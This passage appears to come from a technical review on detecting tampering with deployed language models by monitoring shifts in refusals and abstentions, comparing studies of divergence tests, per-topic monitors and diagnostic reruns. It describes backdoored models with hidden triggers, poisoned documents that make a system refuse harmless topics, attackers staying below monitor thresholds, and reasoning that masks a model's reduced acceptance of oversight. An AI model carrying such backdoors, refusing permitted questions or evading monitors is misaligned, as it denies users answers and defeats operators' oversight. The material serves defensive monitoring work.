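Richter and colleagues tried their betting test on three open chat models. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and kept ten altered versions. They sent the same prompts to the original and each altered version, and scored the replies for toxicity. The test detected even the least-changed versions in almost 80 percent of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts when a model had changed more. When both sets of replies came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5 percent of runs.

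The researchers also tried the tolerance setting. They set the limit to the difference that changing only the sampling settings produced in one model. The test still flagged all five versions of that model they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and classification. With wider tolerances, it missed the smaller changes, as intended.

Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. An attack on one topic is such a change when the test prompts cover all topics. If the prompts matched the traffic's mix of topics, the vaccine attack in the first abstention profile would raise the overall abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The operator could test each topic separately, but would then need enough prompts for each one.

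### How small a change in refusals is detectable

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how many prompts such a comparison takes for two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its questions test whether a model turns down extra power or resources, accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests.

Kaplan first checked how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Each of 40 model setups answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets differed significantly in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Most of the variation came from randomness in the models' answers and little came from the judge, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

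Kaplan could reliably detect shifts as small as about 3 to 11 percentage points with 30 self-interest questions in six wordings each. For refusals of harmful requests, with 35 questions in one wording each, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 5-point change in refusals would take roughly 170 to 760 questions. That is a lot to ask on every topic, but a successful blocking attack causes a much larger change. About 15 independent questions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 5 to 45 percent. Harmless questions may also allow more precise measurement than harmful ones, because Kaplan's results were most precise where a model nearly always gave the same kind of answer.

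Ordinary fine-tuning can change refusals too. Training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and lowered Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. By itself, a shift in refusals after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan also fine-tuned the models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how far Qwen's rate of acceptable self-interest answers fell compared with training on correct advice alone, and how often Qwen gave harmful medical advice.

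| Harmful share of training data | Fall in points, reasoning on | Fall in points, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 percent harmful advice looked almost the same as the one trained on correct advice. Switching reasoning off revealed a large shift in the same model. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, hid about four-fifths of the shift in this model.

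Nobody has shown that reasoning hides implanted refusals in the same way. But an operator who runs the fixed prompt set only with reasoning on could miss a change that affects customers who use the model with reasoning off. Running the set both ways would avoid this.

Another of Kaplan's experiments produced abstentions directly. Before each question, Kaplan inserted 100 medical exchanges into the conversation, written as though the model had given the answers. When all of those answers were harmful, the unmodified Qwen often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered, but it did not start giving harmful advice. When the exchanges were correct, it answered all 240. A monitor that judges only finished replies would show no change, so the operator has to count unfinished replies as abstentions.

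### One overall score or several

In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged the scores for seven kinds of behaviour. The average did not change after harmful fine-tuning, although the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. That estimate was rough, but the score still fell by 12 points in a repeat with new questions.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same problem with topics. The study simulated a stream of chatbot replies on six topics and lowered the quality of replies on one of them. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, no matter how many replies the stronger of its two judges scored, but a monitor with a separate test for each topic did detect it. The per-topic monitor detected the drop in 41 of 60 runs in the main experiment and in 56 of 60 on a second dataset. Depending on the topic and the aspect of quality, it caught the drop in anywhere from none to all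 of the runs, so separate tests help but do not guarantee detection.

DriftGuard, the comment-moderation system by Xin and colleagues, also combines several monitors. In the test described earlier, its overall measure stayed far below the alarm level. In a second test, with a much larger change, the researchers trained a classifier on one set of comments and ran it on another that people had written to fool such classifiers. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the texts was 0.28, just under the alarm level of 0.30. The share of comments that the classifier labelled toxic rose by 16.5 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed rose by 13.1 points.

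A slightly lower alarm level would have caught the second change but not the first. The results also leave out periods without a change, so they do not show how often the narrower monitors raise false alarms. Counting missed toxic comments requires correct labels, which a live service may get late or not at all. An abstention monitor needs such labels less because a judge can recognize most refusals without knowing the right answer.

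After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains its classifier on difficult recent examples. This would be risky during a suspected attack, since the attacker may have supplied some of those examples.

### Where divergence failed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined a model that refused harmful requests unless a hidden trigger was present. They used KL divergence to compare the first words of its replies to different groups of prompts, but the trigger did not stand out. The largest divergence was between replies to harmless prompts and replies to harmful ones without the trigger, because the model usually began its refusals with "Sorry". With the trigger, it often began with "Sure", as it did for harmless prompts.

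The measure failed to find the trigger because it responded mainly to ordinary refusals. It might detect an attack that makes a model refuse harmless questions, since those replies would begin with "Sorry". But it would also respond to a rise in harmful requests, unless the operator checked whether the requests had changed or the model had started answering the same kinds of requests differently.

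A small change can stand out from the noise in one dataset but not in another. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compared clean windows of up to 500 records with windows in which a tenth of the records were anomalous. Divergence ranked a contaminated window above a clean one 97 percent of the time on one dataset, but 51 percent of the time on another, which is barely better than guessing. The vaccine attack changed 40 percent of the replies in its own row, but much less than a tenth of all replies.

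*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that Jensen–Shannon alerts on simulated records looked like sampling noise. They appeared before any drift and did not vary with the amount of drift. The test examined one variable at a time, so it could miss a change in how two variables relate. An abstention profile records the relationship between topic and outcome, but rows with few requests would still be noisy.

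In Singh's 30-day test without drift, the number of PSI false alarms depended heavily on the number of records per day. With 50 records, PSI raised an alarm every day. With 200, it raised one on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did. Another detector, MMD, also raised few false alarms but missed nearly every real change, so a low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a detector works. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it, so this test provides no evidence that the correction helps.

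A rule that works on one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed drift rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. One rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on the first of these and 1 of 18 on the second. Another rule detected 11 of 18 on the first and 16 of 18 on the second, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 conversations without drift on the first and 3 of 12 on the second. An operator who changes models should therefore set the thresholds again.

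### Refusals that flip by chance

A system can decline a question once and answer it the next time, even though nothing has changed. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions about two people without enough information to choose between them, so "Unknown" was always the right answer. Rath then repeated the questions with different random seeds.

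On the second run, 27 percent of the least stable model's "unknown" answers changed to stereotyped choices, compared with less than 1 percent for the two most stable models. These figures leave out changes to the non-stereotyped choice, so the total share of "unknown" answers that changed could be higher.

Suppose an operator sends 100 test questions about one topic, and the system declines 20. At a flip rate of 27 percent, it would answer about five of those 20 on the next run. If its overall refusal rate is stable, it would also decline about five that it had answered before. Someone comparing the two runs would find about five new refusals and might suspect an attack. To learn the normal flip rate, the operator should run the set several times on an unchanged system.

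A total count has the opposite weakness, because it can miss refusals that shift from some questions to others. In a simulation, Rath moved 5 percent of one model's refusals to other questions while keeping the total the same. Monitoring the overall abstention rate flagged a change in 10 percent of trials, while comparing results question by question flagged one in 95 percent. This matters when refusals rise on one topic and fall on others, as in the models that Wu and colleagues poisoned. An abstention profile would show refusals moving from one topic to another, but not between questions on the same topic.

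### The closest substitutes for a direct test

These studies cover parts of the problem under conditions that differ from an attack on a live service.

| Question about an abstention monitor | Closest evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do separate topic rows reveal a local change? | Li | Quality scores and a simulated drop |
| Can repeated checks keep false alarms low? | Richter and colleagues, Li | Test prompts or simulated streams |
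| How many questions reveal a change in refusals? | Kaplan | Harmful requests and small models |
| Can a monitor find a topic that a model no longer answers properly? | Zhong and Raghunathan | Models trained to forget; requires the weights |

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the method in the last row, which finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most and flags requests that produce unusual activity along them. They tried it on three models that developers had trained to lose particular knowledge or abilities. It flagged 36, 91 and 95 percent of conversations about the removed material, and fewer than 2 percent of ordinary ones. These models gave false or garbled answers more often than they refused, so the method might perform differently on a model with an implanted refusal.

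None of these experiments included blocking documents, which change a system's answers without changing the model, or an attacker who knows about the monitor and tries to stay below its threshold. Researchers could probably test a monitor against blocking documents directly by putting documents from a published attack into a copy of a RAG system and replaying several months of recorded questions. They could then count how many questions the system declines before the monitor raises an alarm, and how many alarms it raises when there is no attack.

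### Tracing an alarm to its cause

When a topic triggers an alarm, the operator should first check the judge. In Li's method, the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of replies that people have already scored. Because the replies never change, a lasting shift in the scores means that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as judge, checks with 200 replies detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Checks with 50 replies, run a quarter as often, detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. An operator who monitors abstention could keep a similar set of replies, labelled as answers or abstentions.

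The way the operator tests these scores also affects the false alarm rate. A common significance test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75 percent of unchanged streams on the first dataset, compared with 3 percent for a betting test.

If the judge is unchanged, the remaining checks narrow down the cause.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Count the affected accounts | One account | A prober or auditor, or text in that account's own conversations |
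| | Many accounts in one application | That application's template or documents |
| | Many accounts in several applications | The model, the filter or a source they share |
| Replay the fixed prompt set | Many more abstentions | The model, filter or template |
| | No change | A document, conversation text or different questions from users |
| Rerun affected requests without retrieved documents | Answers return | A document |
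| Rerun them without the conversation history | Answers return | Text earlier in the conversation |
| Rerun them without the prompt template | Answers return | The template |
| Rerun them with the previous filter | Answers return | A filter update or poisoned filter training |
| Rerun them with the previous model | Answers return | A model update or poisoned training |
| Run them on a full copy of the old system | It declines them too | Different questions from users |

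The operator should change one thing at a time and compare each result with a rerun that changes nothing. The affected requests are ones the system happened to decline, so some will get an answer on a rerun by chance alone. At the highest flip rate that Rath measured, about 24 of 90 declined requests would get an answer on an unchanged rerun. The documents are probably the cause if 80 requests get an answer after the operator removes them, but probably not if only 26 do.

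Removing every document can also mislead, because a system that relies on its collection may then have nothing to answer from. Testing with a copy of the collection saved before the alarm is a fairer comparison. If the system answers again with the old copy, the operator can look for the one responsible by leaving out the newer documents one at a time.

Sometimes two changes will each seem to be the cause of the refusals. For example, a planted passage about poisons might do nothing until a provider makes its filter stricter. Either removing the passage or going back to the old filter would then restore the answers. The operator should remove the passage in any case, but the date of the filter update would not show when someone planted the passage.

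Comparing versions is harder with a hosted model. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names, so the name in a log may not reveal an update, and the old version may no longer be available. Saved answers to the fixed prompt set can partly substitute for it. If both versions are available, the operator should run them at the same time on the same server, because Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same model.

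If the fault is in a model the operator fine-tuned, the unmodified model is a poor comparison, because even harmless training can change refusals. Kaplan compared each model trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct advice. An operator could similarly retrain without the suspect examples, keeping everything else the same. If abstention on the topic returns to normal, those examples probably caused the rise, and the operator can find out who supplied them.
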